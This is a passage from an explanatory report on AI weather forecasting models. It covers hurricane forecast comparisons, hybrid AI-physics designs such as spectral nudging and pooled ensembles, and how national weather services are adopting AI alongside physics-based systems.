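Hurricane Melissa shows how AI forecasts and forecasters' judgement can complement each other. It struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of 82 m/s, equalling the Atlantic record for a landfall. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of any individual model, at least as good as NHC's. But NHC's forecasters had smaller intensity errors than every model up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 21 m/s, they forecast 64 m/s over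 western Jamaica. They gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

A warning based on DeepMind's model alone would therefore have been right about the storm's location but probably less accurate about its strength. NHC's forecasters had DeepMind's forecasts to work with, so their success isn't evidence that they could have done as well without AI.

For Hurricane Erin in August 2025, DeepMind's model had the best track and intensity forecasts up to three days ahead and stayed competitive up to five days, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* also lists it among the best performers for both, alongside some physics-based hurricane models.

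A good overall score doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of peak wind. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared two models on cyclones from 2021 to 2023. GenCast had the better probability score in the areas around the storms but the larger error in peak wind. The study measured accuracy against ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds.

### Why single events cannot settle a ranking

If two models are equally good, one of them will still forecast better than the other in three independent events in a row a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). Real comparisons often include several models, lead times and measures, which makes an impressive result by chance more likely. After Melissa, Wallace Hogsett of NHC told KION that a model's performance over a whole season matters more than its performance on one storm. Google DeepMind gave the same caution about its own model.

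The ranking can also change completely between similar events. Among the six UK storms, the AI models did worst on Isha, which physics-based models forecast well. But both kinds of model struggled with Henk, and the Met Office's wind alerts for it were late and inaccurate. McGovern and colleagues found that performance varied in the same way between tropical cyclones. GraphCast's forecasts settled on nearly the right track for Beryl early on, while all the AI models struggled with the early track of Yagi.

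Disasters are not a random sample of weather either. A storm may do more damage because the official forecast was poor and people weren't ready. Pasche and colleagues point out that choosing events by their impact could therefore make HRES, on which many official forecasts relied, look worse than it usually is. Case studies also leave out the days when nothing happened, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to them too.

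Zhang and colleagues reviewed several of these case studies in slides from May 2026 and found no consistent winner. The Texas freeze shows how misleading one event can be. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather clearly beat HRES there, but HRES did better than both on the cold records of 2020. The overly weak winds forecast for Ciarán are more reliable evidence, because researchers later found the same fault across a whole winter of storms.

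## How AI and physics-based models are combined

AI models often forecast a storm's path well but underestimate its strongest winds, whereas physics-based models produce more realistic winds. Weather centres are therefore combining the two. People call many of these combinations "hybrid", but they use AI in different parts of the forecasting system, which affects how they perform when a record event is unlike anything in the AI's training data.

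Two Met Office scientists sorted the designs into types in a blog post (Shipway and Bain, *What does a "blend" of AI and physics mean*). Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, later gave fuller definitions. Between physics-only and AI-only systems, they distinguish three types:

| Type | How AI and physics interact | Example |
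|---|---|---|
| Integrated hybrid | AI replaces part of a physics-based model, and each affects the other as the forecast runs | NeuralGCM |
| Composite hybrid | The models run separately, and one guides the other | Spectral nudging |
| Augmented | AI adds to or corrects the output after the run | Pooled ensembles, corrected forecasts |

Shipway and colleagues use "hybrid" only for the first two types and "blended" for the whole range. They point out that most AI-only models contain some physics indirectly, because they are trained on reanalyses that a physics-based model helped to produce.

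### AI inside a physics-based model

NeuralGCM, developed at Google, keeps the equations of a physics-based model but uses a neural network in place of the approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other small-scale processes:

new state = old state + time step × (change from the equations + change from the network)

The network's output changes the equations' starting state at the next step, and the equations' results change the network's input. NeuralGCM is also "differentiable": its developers can trace a forecast error back through every step to the network's adjustable numbers, so they can train the network inside the running model. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), this lets them train directly against satellite observations of rain, whose daily cycle conventional models struggle to reproduce.

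The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave gives some idea of how the design performs in unprecedented heat. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) compared NeuralGCM's forecasts with ERA5. The model captured the very high temperatures well two, four and six days ahead, but its peak was about 6 °C too low eight days ahead, and it forecast no heatwave ten days ahead. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found that the model reproduced the event accurately. HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also had unusually large errors more than a week ahead, so these results don't show that NeuralGCM is better than other models.

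In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM further outside its training data by warming the sea surface everywhere by up to 4 °C. Natural year-to-year swings rarely exceed 2 °C in most regions, so the network had not been trained on conditions like those in the warmest runs. NeuralGCM's global temperature and rainfall changed about as much as in physics-based climate models, but its warming high in the atmosphere differed from theirs. In an earlier test by the model's developers, its results had differed from physics-based predictions at 4 °C of warming.

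The equations limit the errors a network can cause in conditions missing from its training data, but they don't correct them. Suppose that in an unprecedented heatwave, sinking air should warm a region by 3 °C a day, and sunshine on dry ground by another 2 °C. The equations handle the sinking air correctly. If the network's training data included no heat this dry and it adds only 1 °C, the forecast becomes too cool by another 1 °C each day. The equations can't be used to detect this error, and they carry the cooler air into the next step. An AI-only model could get any part of the 5 °C wrong.

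Zhang and colleagues expect such hybrids to share physics-based models' ability to extrapolate. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) is more cautious, arguing that networks used to represent unresolved processes have the same problem with unseen conditions as AI-only models, and that training the whole system end to end makes a hybrid more like an AI-only model.

NeuralGCM is also too coarse for most warnings. The version Chen and colleagues tested has grid boxes about 310 km wide at the equator and made storms outside the tropics too large.

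### A physics-based model steered by AI

Spectral nudging keeps the two models separate. The AI model runs first, and its large-scale weather patterns then guide the physics-based model, which computes the local detail.

Canadian government scientists developed the idea for live global forecasting. Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, compared GraphCast with GEM, Canada's physics-based model. GraphCast forecast large-scale patterns better, especially at long lead times, but smoothed out the detail. One day ahead, it noticeably weakened patterns smaller than about 1,000 km. After three to five days, it weakened everything smaller than about 2,500 km. The team therefore steered GEM with only the largest patterns from GraphCast. This improved forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks but hardly changed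 forecasts of their intensity. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) has since made a system of this kind operational.

ECMWF has tested its own version. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, describe a forecast that works like this:

1. A special version of AIFS runs for ten days on a coarse grid of about 120 km, starting from ECMWF's analysis.
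2. The team extracts the patterns in its temperature and in the rotation of its winds that are more than 2,000 km across.
3. At each time step of 7.5 minutes, the physics-based model moves its own large-scale patterns slightly towards those of AIFS.
4. The physics-based model computes everything smaller, along with clouds and rain, on its usual 9 km grid.

The size of each adjustment is

adjustment = (time step / 12 hours) × (AI value − physics value)

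or about 1% of the difference. If AIFS is 4 °C warmer, the physics-based model warms by 0.04 °C in one step. The adjustments reach full strength about 12 hours into the forecast, because the physics-based model does better on its own before then.

Polichtchouk and colleagues ran the system daily from June 2024 to February 2026. It gained 12 to 18 hours of skill outside the tropics, so a five-day forecast was about as good as a forecast of a little over four days had been. In the tropics it gained up to a day and a half. Very poor six-day forecasts of the large-scale pattern, called "busts", fell from 32 to 17 across Europe, North America and East Asia. Busts can lead to missed warnings, so this reduction may be as useful as the better average, though the numbers are small. AIFS on its own had slightly fewer busts than the combined system.

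The team also compared forecasts of extreme weather with station measurements in the Northern Hemisphere, using a score that counts false alarms:

| Weather | Threshold | Change compared with the physics-based model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 35 °C | Errors up to 9% smaller |
| Cold | −10 °C | Errors up to 9% smaller |
| Wind | 8 m/s | Slightly better at longer lead times |
| Rain | 30 mm a day | Up to 5% better over hills and mountains in summer, no significant change in winter |

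The largest gains for heat and cold were over flat land. None of these thresholds is a record, and a wind of 8 m/s is far too weak to need a warning. The results show that steering doesn't harm forecasts of moderately extreme weather, but they leave open how it affects forecasts of record-breaking weather.

### When the AI steers towards the wrong pattern

A record heatwave usually develops under an area of high pressure thousands of kilometres across, which is large enough for the AI to steer. Suppose the AI model misses how strong it will become. Left alone, the physics-based model would make the region 1 °C warmer each day than the AI forecast, or 5 °C warmer after five days. With nudging, the gap stops growing at

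1 °C per day × 0.5 days = 0.5 °C

because the pull towards the AI forecast then cancels the extra warming. The physics would still compute local effects, such as wind warming as it descends a mountainside, but it could not restore most of the missing heat.

This simple case probably exaggerates the effect. Polichtchouk and colleagues deliberately worsened their physics-based model's large-scale forecasts by changing how it represents thunderstorms. Nudging roughly halved the harm to forecasts of temperature and wind high in the atmosphere, but left the harm to forecasts of humidity near the ground about the same. Nudging therefore weakens the large-scale influence of the physics without removing it. That helps when the physics is wrong, but it would also weaken a correct forecast of an unprecedented pattern.

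The risk may be acceptable because AI models have done best on this part of the forecast, including for Storm Ciarán. In ECMWF's test on Storm Amy, the steered forecast made almost five days ahead matched the observed storm better than either model alone. It kept the strong winds over western Scotland that AIFS had weakened. The AI part also needs regular retraining. Adding data from 2021 to 2023 to the final stage of its training improved the hybrid's scores by up to 10%.

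### Steering a whole ensemble

ECMWF has extended nudging to its ensemble. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 50 physics-based members with its own AI member, starting both from the same slightly altered state. If all 50 had followed a single AI forecast, they would have become too similar and their probabilities overconfident.

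In forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, the steered ensemble gained about half a day of skill outside the tropics and up to two days within them. Near the ground, forecasts at weather stations typically improved by only 1 to 3%. ECMWF's AI ensemble, running alone, was still much better at forecasting temperature 2 metres above the ground. It was trained to forecast that temperature directly, while the steered ensemble receives only large-scale guidance and still relies on its own physics for the land surface.

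The October studies found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better, so a service that replaced its AI ensemble with a steered physics-based one could lose some of that advantage. The steered ensemble forecast surface winds better than the AI ensemble, however, and underestimated tropical cyclone winds by 5 to 8 m/s, compared with 12 to 15 m/s for the AI ensemble. The ordinary physics-based ensemble underestimated them by about as much as the steered one, so steering preserved the physics-based model's advantage on wind but did not increase it.

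Steering the physics-based ensemble with AI forecasts increases the computing needed to run the ensemble by about 9%, plus a small amount to produce the AI forecasts. A weather service that stopped trusting the AI could turn off the steering and return to its usual ensemble, but someone would first have to notice a problem with the AI forecasts.

### Improving the first three days

Nudging helps least in the last few days before an event, when most people act on warnings. In *Advancing global weather prediction at ECCC using spectral-nudging-based hybrid NWP-MLWP modelling* (2026), Separovic, Husain and colleagues report that Canada's current design brings negligible improvement in the first 72 hours of a forecast. Smaller weather patterns matter more at that range, but the team can't nudge them towards the AI forecast because the AI model smooths them out.

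The smoothing comes from how the AI model learns. For patterns of a given size, let ρ be the correlation between forecast and truth, and Γ the strength of the forecast pattern as a share of the true strength. The squared error is then proportional to

(1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, a full-strength forecast (Γ = 1) scores 0.80 and a forecast at 60% strength scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, so training rewards the weaker pattern. Separovic and colleagues changed the second term to 2(1 − ρ) for any pattern no stronger than the real one. The full-strength forecast still scores 0.80, but the weakened one now scores 0.96, so training no longer rewards smoothing.

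Training the AI model this way let the team use it to steer smaller patterns. Two to five days ahead, the new hybrid's errors in the lower atmosphere were 5 to 15% smaller than those of Canada's purely physics-based model. Beyond three days in winter and six in summer, its errors were up to 10% larger than the existing hybrid's, so the team is considering the new version only for short forecasts. The new version addresses the smoothing problem, but a model that couldn't extrapolate to a new record would still need a different fix.

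### Pooling AI and physics-based ensembles

A simpler design leaves both ensembles unchanged and counts their members together, as the US hybrid ensemble does. Suppose 20 of 50 physics-based members forecast more than 40 °C for Thursday, and 5 of 50 AI members do. The pooled chance is

(20 + 5) / (50 + 50) = 25%

If the service warns at a 30% chance or higher, it would have issued a warning based on the physics-based ensemble alone, which gave a 40% chance, but not based on the pooled ensemble.

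Whether that is a mistake depends on which ensemble is closer to the truth, and the service can't know that on the day. Pooling protects it from relying entirely on the worse one. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows this:

| | If it reaches 40 °C | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| AI ensemble (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.585 | 0.085 |
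| Pooled ensemble (25%) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

Whether or not the event occurs, the pooled score is better than the average of the two individual scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the ensembles' probabilities. It can still be worse than the better ensemble's score, as in both columns here.

Now suppose that AI members can't exceed the old record at all. Even if all 50 physics-based members forecast a new record, the pooled chance would be only 50%. In general,

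pooled chance = w × AI chance + (1 − w) × physics-based chance

where w is the weight given to the AI ensemble. A service that chose w from accuracy in ordinary weather might set it at 0.7, since AI models often do better there. The pooled chance of a record could then never exceed 30%. The physics can outvote the AI in this design, but it can't correct any of the AI members.

The October results suggest that leaving AI members out of an ensemble can be just as serious an error. The IFS ensemble's forecast of London's record heat in July 2022 was too cool, and adding AI members would probably have improved it.

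Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by looking at the two ensembles separately as well as together. Warning when either one reaches 30% would catch Thursday's heat and a case like London's, but it would also cause more false alarms. A service could also lower the trigger for the pooled ensemble, as it could for a single model that forecasts temperatures that are too low.

Shipway and colleagues think pooling AI and physics-based forecasts may reduce the risk from events outside an AI model's training data. They also cite a 2025 study by Trotta and colleagues in which combining the two improved forecast skill, though that isn't evidence about record-breaking weather. The main drawback is the cost of running and maintaining two systems, which often need different types of computer chip.

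### Correcting and blending the output

AI can also correct a forecast after the model has run. ECMWF's correction for tropical cyclones adjusts the intensity of storms that AIFS has made too weak. For Hurricane Fausto in the eastern Pacific, the corrected forecasts closely followed the storm's strengthening, while the uncorrected ones stayed too weak, according to ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. But all the systems still underestimated the peak intensity of some storms that strengthened rapidly.

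A correction learned from past errors is least certain for events outside the range of its data. In the June study by Biegert and colleagues, recalibration assigned zero probability to new records. Such a correction contains no physics to make up for the missing data, unless the weather service also feeds it a physics-based forecast.

How the service blends the two forecasts matters. If the physics-based model forecasts 42 °C and the AI model 38 °C, averaging them gives 40 °C and hides the more dangerous possibility. Blending the models' probabilities instead keeps 42 °C as a possible outcome, which is more useful to anyone who has to prepare for the heat.

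### Training AI models on simulated extremes

In their April paper, Zhang and colleagues also proposed ways to improve AI models themselves, including training them on simulated extremes. They suggest taking these extremes from simulations of other climates or from a method called ensemble boosting. For example, if a climate model produces a heatwave that peaks at 43 °C, researchers using ensemble boosting return to a point some days or weeks before the peak, change the atmosphere very slightly and run the model again, perhaps a hundred times. Most runs will produce a similar or milder heatwave, but a few may reach 45 °C, and an AI model could then learn from those.

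The evidence for this approach is still indirect. The cyclones in the FourCastNet experiment came from a reanalysis of real weather, so the experiment shows that training on extremes helps a network but doesn't show that simulated extremes work as well. A network trained on simulations would also learn their faults. If the climate model dries out soil too quickly, for example, the network may learn to forecast heatwaves that are too hot, which would lead to more false alarms.

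Met Office scientists already train AI on physics-based simulations for the related task of adding local detail to coarse climate projections. Shipway and colleagues say the problems they still have to solve include performance on extremes and on conditions outside the training data. Training on simulated data evidently doesn't solve these problems unless the data contain the right extremes.

A hybrid model can help find such extremes. In the journal version of their heatwave study, Whittaker and Di Luca (2026) used NeuralGCM to work backwards from the heat to the starting conditions that would intensify it most. For the Pacific Northwest, they simulated a heatwave up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble. Their aim was to estimate how bad a heatwave could get, but the same search could supply training examples. The examples would need checking against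 a conventional physics-based model, because NeuralGCM's neural network may not have been trained on such extreme heat.

### Physical constraints and extreme-value statistics

Developers can also penalise an AI model for breaking physical laws during training:

training error = forecast error + λ × violation of the law

Here λ sets the weight given to the law. The penalty might apply when winds and pressure don't relate as the law requires. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute have tried a related approach with their AI model FastNet, using physical consistency to guide its training. Tom Dunstan, who works on FastNet at the Met Office, said this can improve the representation of high-impact weather "without compromising accuracy" (Met Office, *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*).

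That is encouraging for storms, whose winds and pressure are closely linked, but it is less clear that constraints would help with record heat. A forecast of 41 °C for an afternoon that reaches 45 °C can satisfy every physical law in the penalty and still be 4 °C too cool. Preventing that error would require constraints on the processes that control the heat, including sunshine and evaporation from the soil.

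The last proposal comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates how likely events are beyond those on record. It starts from a high threshold that past weather has crossed fairly often. For many kinds of data, the chance that a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ how quickly the chance falls for the most extreme values. Suppose an ensemble gives a 20% chance of more than 38 °C, and past hot days suggest a β of 1.5 °C. The chance of higher temperatures then depends on ξ:

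| Temperature | Chance if ξ = −0.1 | Chance if ξ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 41 °C | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Above 44 °C | 0.12% | 0.006% |

At 44 °C, a small change in ξ alters the answer almost twentyfold, and a service would have to estimate ξ from a limited number of very hot days. A negative ξ also implies an absolute maximum, which is 45.5 °C when ξ is −0.2. A bad estimate could therefore impose the cap that the April researchers want to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest only that the theory may be adaptable to AI weather models, and their paper includes no test of this.

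## What national weather services run and what still depends on physics-based models

The simplest way to combine AI and physics is to run a model of each kind and let forecasters compare the results. ECMWF, the US National Weather Service and DWD were doing this before the April study recommended it. The table shows the progress seven weather services had made with AI in 2026.

| Service | AI system | In operation since | Type of forecast | Role in warnings |
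|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single, AIFS ENS | February 2025, July 2025 | Single, ensemble of 51 | Supplies national services, which issue the warnings |
| US National Weather Service | AIGFS, AIGEFS, HGEFS | December 2025 | Single, ensemble of 31, mixed ensemble of 62 | Guidance for forecasters |
| DWD (Germany) | AICON | March 2026 | Single | Complements the physics-based model; meteorologists decide on warnings |
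| Korea Meteorological Administration | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet | 2024 | Single | No published role |
| MeteoSwiss | COALITION-4 (thunderstorms, one hour ahead) | Before summer 2026 | Probabilities | Automatic alerts |
| MeteoSwiss | Five-day forecast on a 1 km grid | Demonstrator only | Single | None yet |
| Met Office (UK) | FastNet | In development | – | None yet |
| Météo-France | Regional prototype | In development | – | None yet |

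### AI systems in operation

ECMWF ran AIFS as a public test from October 2023 and made the single-forecast version operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble version became operational on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both versions beat their physics-based counterparts on most variables, typically with errors 5 to 15% smaller in forecasts several days ahead. Tropical cyclone intensity is again an exception.

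When ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026, it accepted slightly larger average errors in the single forecast to reduce smoothing. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, consider the sharper forecast more useful even though it scores worse. That is sensible for a model people consult before storms, though a sharper forecast can still put the strongest winds in the wrong place.

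The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, introduced three forecasting systems together, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). AIGFS gives a single forecast. Wang, Cui and colleagues made it by further training a Google DeepMind model, and their paper, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025), describes it as an emulator of GFS, NOAA's physics-based model. AIGEFS is an AI ensemble of 31 forecasts, and HGEFS combines these with 31 from GEFS, the physics-based ensemble. In NOAA's early tests, HGEFS consistently did better than either ensemble alone, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

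In NOAA's announcement, administrator Neil Jacobs credited the new models with better forecasts of large-scale weather and tropical cyclone tracks, and with "faster delivery of forecast products to meteorologists and the public". Researchers have found the same strengths in other AI models. Jacobs did not claim similar improvements in forecasts of peak winds or record temperatures.

DWD began routine runs of its AI model, AICON, on 3 September 2025 and released the data on 2 March 2026, according to weather.us. AICON produces a new forecast every three hours, and the longest extend to 180 hours. DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) describes the physics-based model, ICON, as still the heart of its forecasting system.

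The Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA) has used AI models for longer than most weather services, according to Shin, Choi and Park (European Meteorological Society annual meeting abstracts, 2026). The April study tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, both of which KMA runs, so its results apply more directly in Korea than at services with newer models. KMA's AI models have also underestimated heavy summer rain, which the April study didn't cover. Shin and colleagues want to correct these underestimates with post-processing.

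MeteoSwiss has the most explicit plan to replace existing systems. Its demonstrator runs every six hours and matches or beats the service's physics-based regional model on standard scores for single forecasts. Spirig and colleagues, who are building it, write in an EMS abstract that they aim to turn it into an ensemble and gradually replace parts of the current systems.

The Met Office and Météo-France have been slower to adopt AI for the forecast itself. The Met Office's operational blend still consists of physics-based models and a short-range forecast extrapolated from current weather, although its scientists are testing a blend that includes ECMWF's AI ensemble. At Météo-France, Roquet (2025) counted 93 AI projects, including 49 on post-processing and 13 on forecasting. In July 2026, Météo-France was recruiting a researcher to add land-surface data, including snow cover, to a forecasting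 prototype for part of western Europe (Météo-France, 2026).

### Retired models and warnings from AI alone

None of these services has retired a global physics-based model. ECMWF plans the next upgrade to its model for the second quarter of 2027 and another after it installs a new supercomputer, according to slides from ECMWF (2026). DWD's next supercomputer, due from 2027, will train AI models and run physics-based ones in much greater detail. Kirstine Dale, who leads the Met Office's work on AI, expects AI to be combined with physics-based models rather than replace them, AI Magazine (2026) reports. She said "physics still matters" partly because of rare events such as major heatwaves.

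None of them issues warnings days ahead from AI alone, either. The closest case is COALITION-4, which forecasts heavy rain, lightning and hail over Switzerland up to 60 minutes ahead. The operational version uses radar, lightning detectors and a terrain map, but no physics-based forecast. Hamann, Buzzi and colleagues write in an EMS abstract that it already supports fire brigades and civil protection agencies. MeteoSwiss planned to begin sending COALITION-4 alerts automatically to the public's phones in summer 2026.

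This is much easier than forecasting a record heatwave three days ahead, because many of the storms are already visible on radar and MeteoSwiss can check each forecast within the hour. The team has tested the system over six thunderstorm seasons. The April study examined forecasts for half a day to ten days ahead, so it provides little evidence about whether such alerts are safe.

No service has publicly attributed a change in its operations to the April study. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet, which it had offered as experimental products, on 12 May, 13 days after the study appeared. This was part of an upgrade to AIFS that ECMWF had been testing since at least mid-April, before the study appeared, and it gave no sign of having lost confidence in AI. National services that consulted those four models on ECMWF's website can now use a newer AI model instead.

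### What AI forecasts take from physics-based systems

Every AI model in the table that forecasts more than an hour ahead needs a starting state from physics-based data assimilation. KMA runs the same AI models from its own analysis, from ECMWF's and from that of the Met Office's physics-based Unified Model, so it can measure how much the quality of the starting state affects the forecast.

Shin and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather generally beat a physics-based model when started from the same analysis. The AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based model when started from ECMWF's analysis, but not when started from KMA's. A service with a weaker analysis therefore can't close the whole gap to ECMWF by adopting a better AI model.

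Part of the difference may arise because the networks learned from ECMWF data. Even an accurate Korean analysis may differ slightly from anything in their training. KMA's comparison can't separate this effect from the quality of the analysis, but training a network on KMA's own past analyses would help. DWD took that approach with AICON, which learned from ICON analyses and also starts its forecasts from one.

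Taimar Ala, who heads Estonia's Environment Agency, told ERR News' *Weatherman* that if services switched off physics-based forecasting, AI would "start making mistakes fairly quickly and eventually tell us nonsense". He is right about data assimilation. If it stopped on Monday, a forecast made the following week would still have to start from Monday's weather, and within about two weeks new forecasts would be worthless. His argument doesn't apply to the ten-day physics-based forecast, which AI models don't need.

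The training data also come from physics-based systems. ECMWF trained the current AIFS ensemble first on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then on its operational analyses for 2018 to 2024, and used no observations directly. For AICON, DWD made its own reanalysis covering 2010 onwards, which takes up 6.45 petabytes (Prill, 2025). MeteoSwiss runs a real-time AI model trained on a 2 km archive of its former physics-based model (Merker, 2026). If services stopped improving their physics-based systems, the data available to train later AI models would stop improving too.

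#### When the physics-based model changes

An AI model's forecasts can also get worse when the physics-based model is improved. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a new version of its physics-based system that models sea ice better and links the ocean and atmosphere more closely. Its analysis differed from the one AIFS had learned from. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that, in tests, starting the old AIFS from the new analysis raised errors in temperature 2 metres above the ground by up to 20%.

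A loss of that size could affect warnings. Under the earlier rule, a service warns once there is a 10% chance of reaching 40 °C. If a forecast's typical uncertainty is 2 °C, the service should warn when the forecast reaches 37.4 °C. If the uncertainty grows by 20%, to 2.4 °C, it should warn at 36.9 °C. A service that didn't notice the change would warn too late or miss some events.

ECMWF avoided most of the problem by retraining AIFS and upgrading both systems on the same day. Chantry and colleagues had only five months of data from early versions of the new physics-based system. When the final training step used those months alone, the network either learned too little or fitted them too closely. Mixing them with several years of older analyses worked better. Even so, when the team scored each version against its own analysis, the new single forecast's temperature errors in parts of the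 Arctic were up to 30% larger than the old one's. The network hadn't fully learned how the new system treats snow on sea ice.

The losses were less evident when the forecasts were compared with observations, and by that measure the AI ensemble still generally forecast Arctic temperatures better than the physics-based ensemble.

ECMWF could prepare because it controls both systems. Other organisations, including KMA and Google DeepMind, also start AI models from ECMWF's analysis. Unless they retrained those models, the models may have lost some accuracy in May.

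### Forecasting directly from observations

An AI model that started from observations would no longer need a physics-based analysis. ECMWF is developing one called GraphDOP, which Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, describe. It makes a forecast in three steps:

1. One part of the network takes in 12 hours of measurements from satellites, weather stations and other instruments, and turns them into an internal description of the atmosphere on a grid of about 1°.
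2. A second part moves this description forward three hours at a time.
3. A third part converts the result into the measurements that instruments would make, at any place and time.

The model forecasts further ahead by feeding its own predicted measurements back in as the next input. It uses no reanalysis or physics-based forecasts during training or when it runs.

Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model for June 2022, checking both against direct measurements. Higher in the atmosphere, outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that, the physics-based model was more accurate. Near the ground in the Northern Hemisphere, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and stayed smaller until about day four. Its wind errors were smaller through day ten.

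These results are remarkable for a model trained without analyses, but GraphDOP is not yet ready to be used for warnings. It learned to predict the readings of weather stations, which gives it an advantage over a model that predicts the average over a grid box. Post-processing the grid-box forecasts would remove some of that advantage. The developers trained GraphDOP on squared error, which tends to weaken the extremes in its forecasts, so a low average error for wind doesn't mean that it forecasts damaging winds well. It also did worse in winter, possibly because it had too few observations of snow.

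ECMWF has begun work on running GraphDOP in real time. Florian Pappenberger, then its deputy director-general, said in ECMWF's *The AI revolution* that he expected forecasts made directly from observations "soon". DWD is trying a less radical change, using AI within data assimilation, according to DKKV. Either approach could remove the need for a physics-based starting state, but would not by itself help a network forecast weather more extreme than its training data. Observations from the satellite era contain no more record heatwaves than ERA5 does.

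### The cost of running both

NOAA's figures show why a service with a physics-based model can add AI so cheaply. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that GFS needs, according to Carrier Management (2026). The AI ensemble needs 9% as much as the physics-based ensemble, ForecastWatch reports. If the physics-based ensemble costs 100 units to run, then

both ensembles = 100 + 9 = 109 units

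NOAA doubles its ensemble from 31 to 62 members with about a tenth more computing. Adding a second physics-based ensemble of 31 members would double the computing.

In the same figures, the physics-based ensemble accounts for 100 of the 109 units, or 92%, so a finance ministry could reasonably ask whether it is worth the money. Dropping it would save less than 92% of a service's whole computing bill, however, because the service would still have to pay for data assimilation, which these figures don't appear to include.

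They also leave out the expense of training, as NOAA's Daryl Kleist pointed out, according to TechSpot. NOAA avoided much of that expense by starting from a model Google DeepMind had already trained.

Retraining after an upgrade should take much less computing than the original training. ECMWF first trained its current AI ensemble for 300,000 steps, then adapted it to recent analyses in 7,900. If each step takes about the same computing, the adaptation needed less than 3% as much. Retraining also takes staff time, and someone has to run the new physics-based system for months beforehand to produce the data.

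### Services without a supercomputer

Many countries can't afford to run a global physics-based model or a detailed regional one. They rely on larger centres' forecasts, which use grids too coarse to represent local storms. Without AI, they may have no forecast of their own. According to slides from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, AI could give such countries more autonomy in forecasting and early warning if it is validated first.

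According to WMO, its pilot project in Malawi combines Bris, an AI model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, with Forecast-in-a-Box, an ECMWF system for running forecasts. Bris uses a fine grid over one region and a coarse one elsewhere, so it can forecast local weather without computing fine detail for the whole globe. The original Nordic version had a grid spacing of about 2.5 km inside the region and 30 km outside.

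The Malawi project is still experimental, and success in Norway doesn't guarantee success there. Malawi's heavy rain comes largely from tropical thunderstorms, and a country with few weather stations has less data for finding a model's errors. Its forecasters can't run their own physics-based model to follow the April advice, but they can compare the AI forecast with a forecast from a larger centre.

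The China Meteorological Administration has built an online platform for that kind of comparison. It shows five global physics-based models alongside two AI models, ECMWF's AIFS and China's Fengqing. The heavy computing is done centrally so that forecasters can use the platform over a slow connection. Shunan Yang reports in an EMS abstract that the platform has supported forecasts of more than 50 severe weather events in over 30 countries and regions.

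The platform also combines several models into warning products. For heavy rain in 2025, these scored 26% better or more than physics-based forecasts on the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The best score was 0.226, so there were still more than three misses or false alarms for every correct forecast. Yang doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of combining models, which often improves forecasts by itself.

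WMO's guidance encourages AI but doesn't endorse relying on it untested. At an extraordinary congress in October 2025, its member states backed measures to promote AI (*World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*). WMO calls rigorous verification "essential" before services use AI products operationally, and its experts are developing common ways to compare AI, physics-based and hybrid systems. In *AI for Seamless Numerical Weather-Climate Prediction*, WMO says it is still unknown how well AI models forecast extreme events. That is now too sweeping for record heat, but it remains fair for floods in a country like Malawi.

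### Germany's prototype for automated warnings

Faster forecasts do little to speed up warnings if someone still has to read them all first. DWD is developing a prototype that automatically drafts warnings for wind gusts, frost and rain up to seven days ahead. The work is part of RainBoW, a programme to renew Germany's warning system. Felsberg, Königer and colleagues describe the prototype in two EMS abstracts.

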